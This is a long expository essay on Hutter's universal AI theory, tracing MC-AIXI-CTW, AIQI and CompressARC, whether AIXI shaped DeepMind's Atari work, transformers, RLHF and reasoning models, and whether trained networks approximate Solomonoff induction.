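Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree sorts histories into groups and splits a group when a statistical test shows that doing so would help to predict reward. Active-LZ builds on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is related to the method used in zip files. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all eight tasks. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it couldn't handle noughts and crosses at all because it has to go through all 19,683 possible observations on every turn. U-Tree did well on most tasks but became too slow for long runs. Veness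 and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree because no reference implementation was available, and they tuned it separately for each task. This was a reasonable effort to make the comparison fair, though both rivals came from the same small area of the field.

They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compares only the immediate actions, simulating random play after each one. It did about as well on most tasks, but on Extended Tiger its average reward per move was −0.97, compared with 3.97 for the full agent. They concluded that on such modest tasks an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

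The ninth task was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The agent received 16 bits per move, which encoded adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It could not see the whole 17 × 17 maze or the exact positions of the four ghosts. Nobody knows the best possible score, and Veness and colleagues ran only their own agent. The agent's reward rose with more experience and with more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight.

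The agent's memory was short. In Pacman, one action and its percept take up 26 bits, so a tree 96 bits deep covers fewer than four moves. It cannot represent that the agent ate the food in a corridor ten moves ago.

Veness and colleagues name two main limits. The agent does poorly in any world that a small tree can't predict, and they did not think it could realistically cope with real images or sound. The long planning horizon that leads AIXI to explore when exploring is useful also took too much computation, so they made the agent take some actions at random. In Pacman, almost all its moves were random at first, and the chance of a random move was still about 37 per cent after 100,000 moves.

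Veness and colleagues had asked whether AIXI could inspire a practical algorithm, and these experiments showed that it could. But the agent is not universal in Hutter's sense. It easily learns to predict an alternating sequence, but it will never do better than chance on the digits of pi, which AIXI would eventually predict.

### Later versions

The paper suggested letting the trees branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, instead of only on the latest bits. In 2022 Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng, one of the original group, built an agent that does this. It expresses the questions in formal logic, and a separate procedure picks those that help to predict reward. For an agent managing an epidemic, one question could be whether the infection rate has been rising. They tested the agent on simulated epidemics spreading through large networks of contacts. It handles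 much more complex environments than the trees of 2010, but the designer has to supply the vocabulary for the questions.

Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues published in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of searching for the best plan as AIXI does. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) agree with the researcher Cole Wyeth that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality rests on unjustified assumptions. They prove a slightly weaker result without those assumptions, for a version that sometimes acts at random.

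Their own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts the total reward over the next H steps for each available action, without modeling the environment. It picks the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fraction of random choices. Practical reinforcement learning has long used such "model-free" methods, but AIXI and all previous agents with comparable guarantees rely on a model.

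The main difficulty is that the agent learns each total late. If H is four, the total that began at step 98 is not complete until after step 101, so the agent can't use it for the decision at step 100. AIQI therefore runs several predictors in rotation. The one for step 100 learns from the totals that began at steps 96, 92, 88 and so on, all of which are complete by then.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually performs within any chosen margin of the best possible in every environment of the class it covers. Agents that never act at random, including AIXI, have no such guarantee. The proof assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the predictors' hypotheses include the true pattern of AIQI's own rewards. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, so the exact agent remains incomputable.

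AIQI has a disadvantage when it learns from another agent's history. Suppose a task has several steps and gives a reward of 1 if every action is "push", 0 if the first action is "push" but a later one is not, and 0.2 if the first action is anything else. If the other agent kept pushing to the end in only one of every ten attempts that started with "push", the average reward for those attempts was 0.1. AIQI learns that average and avoids starting with "push". AIXI would learn the rules from the same history and find that pushing at every step gives 1.

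Kim and Lee also wrote a computable version of AIQI that uses context-tree weighting, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. The AIQI version earned more reward in the same amount of time on all three. To keep the running time manageable, they ran MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000 steps, versus 100,000 for their own agent, and cut its simulations on the grid to 40 per move. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment therefore shows that the AIQI version takes less computation to run. It provides little evidence about harder problems, since all three tasks come from the 2010 paper.

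Other researchers have kept the universal machine and approximated Solomonoff's predictor by training neural networks on the output of random programs.

### CompressARC

The closest recent practical result came from outside this line of work. In 2025 Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University published CompressARC, which solves puzzles from the original ARC test by looking for a short description of each one. CompressARC uses no pretraining and starts each puzzle with a new, randomly initialized network of about 76,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

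The network outputs a probability for the colour of every cell in the puzzle, including the cells of the missing answer. Training adjusts the network and a small set of input numbers to reduce a penalty, which estimates the length in bits of a program that would print the known grids. The penalty counts the bits needed to specify the input numbers plus the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. It doesn't include the missing answer, so the network can fill in those cells with any colours. The hope is that a short description of the known grids will also produce the right answer.

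This is close to Solomonoff induction, but it keeps one good description instead of averaging over all of them, and it searches a single family of networks instead of all programs. These restrictions let Liao and Gu use ordinary neural network training instead of an exponential search. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. It solved 20 per cent of the puzzles in the public evaluation set and about 35 per cent of those in the easier training set.

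CompressARC's 20 per cent is far below the 97.5 per cent that Claude Opus 5 reached on the original ARC-AGI, but Opus 5 had learned from an enormous body of data, while CompressARC trained only on the puzzle it was solving. However, Liao and Gu designed the network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and gave it operations suited to shapes on a grid. In Chollet's terms, these are priors, and they replaced some of the experience that other systems get from training.

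## What the builders of successful systems drew on

The computable versions of AIXI stayed small, but engineers can learn from a theory without running it. A theory can supply an algorithm, as Hutter's formula did for MC-AIXI-CTW, or an objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. It can settle a design choice in a system whose main idea comes from elsewhere. It can motivate people by persuading them that a goal is reachable and worth years of work. It can also explain a system after someone has built it, which may help later builders but can't have helped the first ones.

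A borrowed algorithm or objective appears in a paper's equations, and researchers normally cite where they got it. If a theory is absent from both the equations and the citations, it probably supplied neither the algorithm nor the objective. Researchers rarely state their motives in technical papers, so the evidence for those is who worked with whom and what people later said about their reasons.

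### What Legg and Hutter expected

In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the doctoral thesis he wrote under Hutter, Legg hoped that incomputable models would "someday guide us towards powerful computable models". He didn't think this had happened yet. He called the attempts so far "a mere shadow" of the theory and said that mainstream researchers had adopted none of the resulting algorithms.

Legg's thesis contains one modest practical result. In temporal-difference learning, an agent estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and corrects that estimate using its estimate for the next situation. The size of each correction depends on a learning rate, which people usually tune by hand. Hutter derived a formula for the rate from statistical principles, and Legg tested it. On a small grid where wind pushes the agent off course, an agent using the formula eventually earned more reward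 than a standard agent that Legg had tuned with considerable effort, though each step took about 1.7 times as long. Legg lists this work among the efforts to scale AIXI down.

Legg also considered simulating the brain and evolving intelligent programs, and said that nobody could estimate how likely any of these routes was to succeed. He suggested using the universal intelligence measure to decide which evolved programs survive, but no leading system came from this plan. He thought that if a theoretical breakthrough came, somebody would more likely discover an elegant algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequences efficiently than derive one from the theory. He listed neural networks among a dozen techniques that might suddenly advance, given the right theoretical insight. Neural networks did advance, particularly at predicting sequences, but mostly without such an insight.

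Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, was more confident. He called MC-AIXI-CTW a "practical breakthrough" and believed the theory would speed up the whole field. He also thought disagreement about what intelligence is had held up progress, which is close to the theory-first claim. He described most AI research as working upwards from existing algorithms and his own as working downwards from a general principle, and suggested that practical intelligent machines might arrive when the two met.

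After MC-AIXI-CTW learned a version of Pacman, Hutter proposed moving on to the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s. It would be "sensational", he wrote, if a single algorithm could learn them all by trial and error, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could probably do it. Less than two years later, researchers at DeepMind, the company Legg had co-founded in 2010, had a single learning method that could play seven such games, but it was not a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW.

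### AlexNet and the deep Q-network

The DeepMind program built on a success in image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition with a neural network now known as AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s that detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Its builders used a simpler kind of unit that made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. One minor component imitated how active neurons in the brain suppress their neighbours. None of these choices came from a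 theory of general intelligence, and the builders expected better results to come from faster cards and larger datasets.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected a convolutional network to Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Their deep Q-network receives the game screen and estimates, for each possible action, the discounted total reward that would follow. After each move, training shifts the estimate towards

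reward just received + discount factor × highest estimate for the next screen

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the move earned 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had estimated 5 for the move, training raises that estimate.

This rule comes from the Bellman equation, part of the mathematics of sequential decisions that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, so a formal theory did supply the algorithm here. AIXI uses the same mathematics for planning, and Hutter names Bellman among its sources, but the deep Q-network took it from reinforcement learning, not AIXI.

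Other results in reinforcement learning theory had discouraged this approach. Two decades earlier, a backgammon program called TD-Gammon had combined a neural network with a similar learning rule and played better than any human. Similar attempts at chess and Go were less successful, and researchers then showed that combining Q-learning with non-linear networks could make the estimates diverge. Most of the field turned to simpler linear methods, which had stronger convergence guarantees. Mnih and colleagues returned to neural networks without any proof that training would converge. To make training more stable, they used an older technique called experience replay, in which the program stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples of them, so that long runs of nearly identical screens don't dominate. They saw no divergence in their experiments.

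The same network design and settings worked on all seven games. The program averaged 168 points at Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player, and it also beat the human at Enduro and Pong. It did much worse at games that need longer plans, scoring 1,705 points at Seaquest against the human's 28,010.

The program has very little in common with the agent that Hutter hoped would learn these games.

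| | MC-AIXI-CTW playing Pacman | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Input for each move | 16 bits that its designers chose | The last four screens, each 84 × 84 pixels |
| Model of the game | A mixture of context trees | None |
| Choice of action | Simulates several hundred futures | Takes the action with the highest estimate, or sometimes a random one |

### The links between AIXI and DeepMind

The 2013 paper cites nothing by Solomonoff, Hutter or Legg, but three of its seven authors had links with them. David Silver co-authored the MC-AIXI work. Daan Wierstra was in the reading group that checked most of Legg's thesis for errors and unclear passages. Legg also thanked Alex Graves, a colleague at the Swiss institute where Legg did his doctoral research.

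Mnih and colleagues took their games from the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues created it as a test of general ability and described it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). One of them was Joel Veness, the lead author of the MC-AIXI work, and the paper's opening paragraph cites Hutter's book and Legg's thesis among the attempts to formalise general AI. Bellemare and colleagues argue that a few artificial problems can't show general ability, and that a good test needs varied and interesting tasks made by someone other than the experimenter. They tuned their own programs on five games and then tested them on fifty others.

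Veness had worked on AIQ with Legg a year earlier. The newer test replaces AIQ's random programs with games that people designed for other people, so it keeps the theory's emphasis on breadth but drops its weighting by simplicity.

They also tried the kind of tree search that MC-AIXI-CTW uses, with the game software as a perfect model. Their two search methods together beat the learning programs and simple baselines on 49 of 55 games, but each move took about 15 seconds. The deep Q-network doesn't use search.

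The DeepMind team published a longer study in 2015, covering 49 games. Legg and Veness were now co-authors, and the statement of contributions credits both, among others, with conceiving the problem and the technical framework. The study cites Legg and Hutter's paper on universal intelligence when it calls wide competence a central goal of general AI. Veness apparently remained attached to the theory, as his Google email address on the title page of *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) begins with "aixi".

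This is good evidence that universal AI motivated some of DeepMind's researchers, and the theory probably influenced their choice of test. We can't know whether the company would have existed, or pursued general agents so early, if Legg had written a different thesis. The links don't show that the theory supplied the algorithm. In Silver's case, the clearest borrowing went the other way, since MC-AIXI-CTW took its search method from computer Go.

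### Language models

In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. They wanted better and faster machine translation. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, so a computer couldn't process all the words at once. Some already used attention, which lets the network draw on the most relevant words in a sentence, wherever they are. The researchers kept attention and removed the word-by-word reading. Their larger model set a new record for English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

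A small design choice in the transformer came from theory. To decide how much attention one word should pay to another, the network multiplies two lists of 64 numbers together, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the entries are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of 64, so its typical size is 8. This calculation uses only elementary statistics. The designers suspected that sums that large make the network give nearly all its attention to one word, after which training hardly changes anything, so they divided the sums by 8.

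OpenAI pretrained GPT-2 (2019), a transformer, on text from eight million web pages. Its builders argued that good prediction requires learning the tasks that the text demonstrates. For example, if a page has an English sentence followed by "in French" and a translation, a network can predict the translation only if it can translate. They credited earlier work in which a single network handled many language tasks, each phrased as a question in ordinary words. GPT-3 (2020) used the same approach with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and its builders cited scaling laws as a reason to expect further gains from size.

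Pretraining minimises log loss, the measure used in the convergence theorem for Solomonoff's predictor. The builders of language models didn't need Solomonoff's theory to find this objective. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the predictability of English in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Speech recognition researchers at IBM were training statistical models to predict words by the 1970s. Solomonoff's predictor and GPT-2 share this objective because both assign probabilities to what comes next in a sequence.

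### Human feedback and reasoning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the strongest personal links to the theory. The 2017 paper that brought the method to modern neural networks has six authors, from OpenAI and DeepMind. They include Legg and Jan Leike, who was also a doctoral student of Hutter's and had proved the results about bad reference machines two years earlier.

Paul Christiano and his colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They trained a second network to assign each clip a reward consistent with these preferences. If the rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the network predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73 per cent. The agent then learned from these predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from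 about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

The prediction rule comes from statistical models of choice developed in the 1950s, and the method extends earlier work on learning from preferences. AIXI was of little help because its formula takes the reward as given, whereas the group wanted to turn human judgments into a reward. Legg and Leike may have cared about that problem because they had studied an agent that would pursue any reward single-mindedly. Legg ended his thesis by urging people to prepare for the effects of such machines. If so, AIXI again influenced practical work by motivating researchers. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3 in a paper that Leike co-wrote. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion.

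The first widely known reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. OpenAI described o1's training only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check where its ideas came from. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its R1 models in January 2025. To make one of them, R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers took a pretrained model and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, which a program could check. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. The researchers built on existing reinforcement learning algorithms and on the earlier finding that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps.

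DeepSeek's researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which MC-AIXI-CTW uses for planning, and cited the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as their inspiration. They abandoned it because a language model has far more options for each token than a Go player has for each move.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI also suggests building a general agent by adding explicit planning to a strong predictor. They consider it an open question how far models tuned by reinforcement learning come to plan implicitly. Such models do resemble the agent AIXI suggests, but DeepSeek's paper gives a different history of how they were developed.

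### Compression as an idea about intelligence

The best case for an influence on language models comes from compression. In 2006 Hutter started a contest, now usually called the Hutter Prize, for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. He explains in his 2012 article that compressing data well requires finding regularities in it, as does predicting it well. He chose Wikipedia because it is a snapshot of human knowledge, and argued that its ultimate compressor would have to "understand" that knowledge. The contest would measure file sizes in place of intelligence, which is hard to define.

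This looks much like the argument made for GPT-2 thirteen years later. A predictor can be turned into a compressor that uses about log2(1/p) bits for a token it gave probability p, so the total log loss is roughly the length of the compressed text. A model with an average loss of 3 bits per token would compress a million tokens to about 375 kilobytes.

The Hutter Prize pushed its entrants away from large networks. Because it follows Kolmogorov complexity, the program that restores the text counts towards the size of the entry, and computing time is limited. The original text was 100 megabytes, which Hutter later raised to one gigabyte. GPT-3's parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a model of that kind could never win. GPT-3's builders wanted good predictions on new text and didn't count the network's size against it. Successful entries have mostly mixed the predictions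 of many small models on an ordinary processor.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and GPT-2 and co-founded OpenAI, has used the theory more directly. In August 2023 he gave a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley about why unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, works. He asked the audience to imagine compressing two collections of data together, such as a large body of web text and a smaller set of examples of some task. Suppose a perfect compressor needs 100 megabytes for the first and 10 for the second separately, but only 104 for both together. It saves 6 megabytes by using structure that the two collections share, so what it learned from the web text helps with the task. A predictor of all the text should therefore learn what is useful for the task without anyone labelling examples.

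Sutskever's ideal compressor is the one that defines Kolmogorov complexity (K). The forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* describes how he moved from K to its conditional form, the length of the shortest program for one object given another. He treated training a large neural network as a practical substitute for the ideal compressor because training searches through a very large set of possible computations. The post also mentions a question about where the analogy fails, since the order of the data affects the training of a network but not the ideal compressor.

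The compression view could have influenced the GPT models, since Sutskever called it an old idea from 2016, according to the news site The Decoder, and the first GPT model came two years later. In 2017 he and his OpenAI colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. According to a book chapter published by Manning, they found that a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though the network had not been trained to detect sentiment. Sutskever has used this result to illustrate his view. According to one listener's summary of the Berkeley talk, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, the 2016 results shaped his thinking, and according to the forum post, he has found the compression view helpful since then.

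He was describing how he thought, not crediting the argument with a decision such as training GPT-2 or making it larger. He also chose the topic because he couldn't discuss OpenAI's current technical work, so the argument may have had influence that the public record doesn't show. The evidence supports at most that an idea from Kolmogorov's theory gave an important builder more confidence in an objective the field already used. That may have been an important motive, since few people expected much from next-token prediction at the time.

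### The assessment in Hutter and Legg's 2026 report

In their June 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues similarly write that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", although Hutter and Legg have more reason than most to claim credit for it. They mention MC-AIXI-CTW as some progress towards practical algorithms, but say that deriving algorithms that scale "remains elusive". They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly give engineers a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

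Their account of what has driven progress fits that judgment. They estimate that each year over the past decade, computing hardware has become about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it has grown about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together these give growth of about 11 times a year, which they round down to ten. They attribute the algorithmic gains largely to many small improvements that add up, and less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

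Genewein and colleagues argue that the theory offers some justification for pretraining a large predictor on very varied data, because such a predictor can be seen as a limited approximation of universal compression. They describe their arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. Developers were already pretraining such networks when their report appeared, so their explanation came after the fact.

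## Do trained neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction?

The idea that a pretrained network is a limited kind of universal predictor rests on an argument about log loss. A network that minimizes expected log loss on data from many sources makes the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of those sources. If the sources included every program, weighted by Solomonoff's prior, the network would have learned Solomonoff induction. But real networks are finite, training is imperfect, and developers train language models on human writing instead of the output of random programs.

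### From log loss to a mixture

Suppose we make each training sequence by picking a coin at random and tossing it many times. Half the coins are fair and half land heads nine times in ten. We train the network only on the results, not on which coin produced them.

Out of 2,000 sequences, we expect 250 from fair coins and 810 from biased ones to begin with two heads. Of these, we expect 125 fair and 729 biased sequences to have heads on the third toss, which is 854 out of 1,060, or 80.6 per cent. After two heads, the network's average log loss is lowest when it assigns heads this probability. The loss is then about 0.71 bits, compared with 1 bit if the network assigns 50 per cent and 0.90 bits if it assigns 95 per cent.

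Bayes' rule also gives 80.6 per cent. After two heads, the probability that the coin is biased is 810/1,060, or 76.4 per cent, and the prediction is the average of the two coins' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. The same reasoning works for every context and any collection of sources. Pedro Ortega, Legg and colleagues at DeepMind set out the general result in 2019.

The network's parameters stay fixed when it reads a new sequence, so it has to infer which coin produced the sequence from the tosses so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. A language model does something similar when it learns a task from a few examples in a prompt. Li and Teng describe training as doing the computation for Bayesian inference in advance, so that each later prediction takes little compute.

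To get Solomonoff's mixture, we replace the coins with programs. We generate each program from random bits, run it, and train the network on the output. By definition, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. In practice we have to limit the programs' length, running time and output. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies in the data converge to M as these limits and the number of samples grow. A network would also converge to M if it could represent those frequencies and training could find them, but the researchers call these assumptions unrealistic.

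They also prove that, under mild conditions, any computable way of choosing programs, not only fair coin tosses, produces a universal predictor if it gives every program a positive probability. This predictor is equal to Solomonoff's on some other universal machine. A designer could therefore favour programs that resemble human tasks without giving up universality.

For a language model, the sources are whatever produced its training text, such as novelists, programmers and forum users. Each source's weight depends on how much text it produced and how much of that the developers kept. Log loss makes the network match these proportions, whether or not they favour short programs.

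### Prediction as compression

A second way to state the argument uses the link between prediction and compression behind the Hutter Prize. Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurs, and divides that part in the same way for each later symbol until the end. If the symbols that occurred had predicted probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the final interval has a width of 1/16, and about four bits are enough to identify a point inside it. A decoder with the same predictor can retrace the steps and recover the symbols.

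The length of the compressed file is therefore almost exactly the total log loss, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on text. Chinchilla compressed image patches to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed speech recordings to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC, a standard audio format. The model must have picked up the regularities of the images and sounds largely from the context, as the mixture argument leads us to expect.

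These figures leave out Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of parameters, which Kolmogorov complexity would count. Good compression is also weak evidence that a network approximates Solomonoff induction, because much of the structure in text, images and sound is statistical. A compressor that looks for repeated or frequent patterns finds nothing in the digits of pi, even though a short program can generate them.

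### A preference for simple functions

The mixture argument assumes unlimited data. With an alphabet of 17 symbols there are about 10^315 sequences of length 256, and any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. A network's predictions on the rest depend on its own biases.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) asked in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* whether one of these biases favours simplicity. They studied the 2^128 functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Networks with random parameters produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. When they weakened this bias by changing the spread of the random parameters, the networks generalised worse.

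The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. For simple functions to keep a substantial share of the total probability, the probability of each function has to roughly halve with each extra bit. Solomonoff's prior has this property, and Mingard and colleagues concluded that the networks' bias toward simple functions was strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions.

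This is the best reason to think that networks share something with Solomonoff's prior that doesn't come from the data. The resemblance is loose, however. Mingard and colleagues estimated complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which detects repetition and would treat the digits of pi as complex, even though a short program can generate them. A network can therefore prefer functions that are simple by that measure without preferring short programs in general.

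### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues applied the main argument by training networks on three kinds of data. The first two had known answers to compare the networks against, and the third came from random programs.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Bits generated by random context trees | Context-tree weighting, which calculates the exact mixture | The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it |
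| 15 tasks such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, all mixed together | The correct answers | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Output of random programs | An upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss | All the networks stayed below the limit |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The other networks were simpler relatives of the LSTM, two of them with an added external memory. Each network came in three sizes, and each size was trained from three random starting points. The largest transformer had only six layers. Training took 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences in total.

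The context trees are the same kind that MC-AIXI-CTW used to model its environment. They provide the clearest evidence in the study because their exact mixture can be computed. On a sample sequence, the transformer's predictions nearly matched those of context-tree weighting. Its average regret, the extra log loss compared with the true source, was as low as the exact mixture's. A network trained only to minimize log loss can therefore learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture over a very large number of hypotheses.

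Grau-Moya and colleagues designed a language for the random programs called BrainPhoque, a variant of the BF language that Legg and Veness used for their intelligence test. It has seven instructions and no input. The generator picks each instruction at random as the program runs and skips unmatched closing brackets, so every program is valid. A program could use 200 memory cells, run for 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

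Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's total loss on a program's output, so they used an upper limit. They removed useless instructions from each program and counted log2 7, or about 2.8, bits for each one left, so the limit for a program with 20 remaining instructions is about 56 bits. The networks needed some skill to stay below the limit, since they saw only the program's output and the limit is calculated from the program itself.

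But the limit is loose because it counts only one program, while the ideal predictor adds up all the programs that print the same output. If a thousand programs of 20 instructions print it, the ideal predictor's loss is at least ten bits lower than the limit. The networks' results therefore don't show how close they came to the ideal. The data were also easier to predict than they sound, because only about one program in 5,000 printed anything irregular. Choosing instructions with better-tuned probabilities raised that share to 2.5 per cent, but Grau-Moya and colleagues had not yet retrained the networks on the richer data.

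They also tested the networks trained on random programs on the other two kinds of data. On the 15 tasks, transformers became slightly more accurate. On the context trees, after retraining with a two-symbol alphabet, LSTMs gained the most over random guessing. This is some evidence that networks learn patterns from random programs that are useful elsewhere, but the gains were small.

When the sequences were four times as long as those in training, the transformers' predictions got much worse soon after symbol 256, where the training sequences ended. Their errors were often ten times those of the other networks, and LSTMs did best. One likely cause is that these transformers use a numerical code for each position in a sequence, and they were not trained on the codes for later positions. But Solomonoff's guarantee covers sequences of any length, and a predictor that has found the program behind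 a sequence should still predict well beyond the training length.

A fixed network also does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each symbol, so it can't directly follow a program that does more computation than that between symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a network imitating programs step by step would need about as many layers as the programs have steps, unless it found shortcuts. A language model can get more steps by writing out intermediate reasoning. But every trained network is still a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is some computable sequence it fails to predict.

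Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in language models might be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they don't claim that their own networks match its universality. Five of them returned to the subject in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, published in the journal *Entropy* in 2026. According to Li and Teng, that article treats training on log loss as learning to compress data by approximating Bayesian prediction over the processes that could have produced the data. It describes the effect of imperfect networks and imperfect training as an important open problem.

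### The claim that every language model does this

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the much stronger claim that ordinary training approximates Solomonoff's prior and ordinary next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction, even without random programs in the training data.

Wan and Mei's proof uses arithmetic coding. For any text x, they construct programs that contain the compressed form of x, the number of tokens to decode and a random seed. A universal machine with the language model built in decodes x and then continues it, with a different continuation for each seed. M(x) already counts these programs, so their combined weight, M′(x), is at most M(x). Lower log loss makes the compressed text shorter, which raises M′(x) towards M(x). Wan and Mei then divide M′ for a text with one more token by M′ for the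 text without it. After rescaling, the result is the model's next-token probability.

The weights in M′ rise as the loss falls, but this doesn't show that they come close to M. For example, a language model that can't calculate pi loses about one bit per digit on a million binary digits from far into its expansion, so M′ gives those digits a weight of around 2^−1,000,000. A program that calculates pi might take a few thousand bits, which puts M above 2^−10,000, and lower loss on ordinary text doesn't narrow this gap.

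The result about next-token prediction is nearly circular. M′ is built from the model's probabilities, so its ratios equal those probabilities, and the same calculation would work for a predictor that always gives every token an equal chance. The claim depends on the assumption that M′ is close to M, which the later version of the paper states explicitly.

Wan and Mei also build the model's parameters into the universal machine, so the parameters add nothing to the length of any program. For a model like Chinchilla, an ordinary universal machine would need an interpreter of about a trillion bits to simulate this one. This illustrates Sterkenburg's point, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M if we can choose the machine to suit it.

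In an experiment, they gave models a few worked examples before asking them to classify text messages, emotions and news stories. Examples the model had been less confident about helped more, especially for smaller models. This finding is useful, but many theories of learning would predict that unfamiliar examples teach more, so it isn't evidence for a link to Solomonoff's prior in particular.

### Measuring 26 models

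Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject Wan and Mei's conclusion. They argue that log loss only makes a network reproduce the distribution it is given, and that nothing in the loss lists programs or halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In Grau-Moya's experiment, they say, the preference for shorter programs came from the program that generated the data. They accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff induction, and that Wan and Mei's construction is valid as a lower bound.

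To test real models, they defined a small class of programs for which the ideal mixture is computable. The 177,591 programs print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a single digit or a short pattern, and the rest calculate each digit from the previous one or two. A constant sequence takes 3.6 bits to describe and a rule using the previous two digits takes 20.4, so the constant sequence has about 117,000 times the weight in the mixture.

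Zenil and colleagues ran 26 model checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from five families with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. They fed each one streams of digits and read off its probabilities for the next digit, rescaled so that those for 0, 1 and 2 added up to one. For comparison they used the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a simple counting rule that gives each digit the probability

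(times seen so far + ½)/(digits so far + 3/2)

A mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log2 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it on any stream. This is the dominance property that Solomonoff's convergence theorem relies on. After 24 digits, every model was more than 3.32 bits behind the KT code on its worst stream. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

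These figures measure the distance from a counting rule rather than from the ideal predictor, but they are still poor. Giving each digit a probability of one third would lose 38 bits over 24 digits, so the model that was 128 bits behind must have given high probability to patterns that weren't there. The median model also did worse than equal guessing on its worst stream, once the KT code's own loss of at least 5.6 bits is added to the model's gap.

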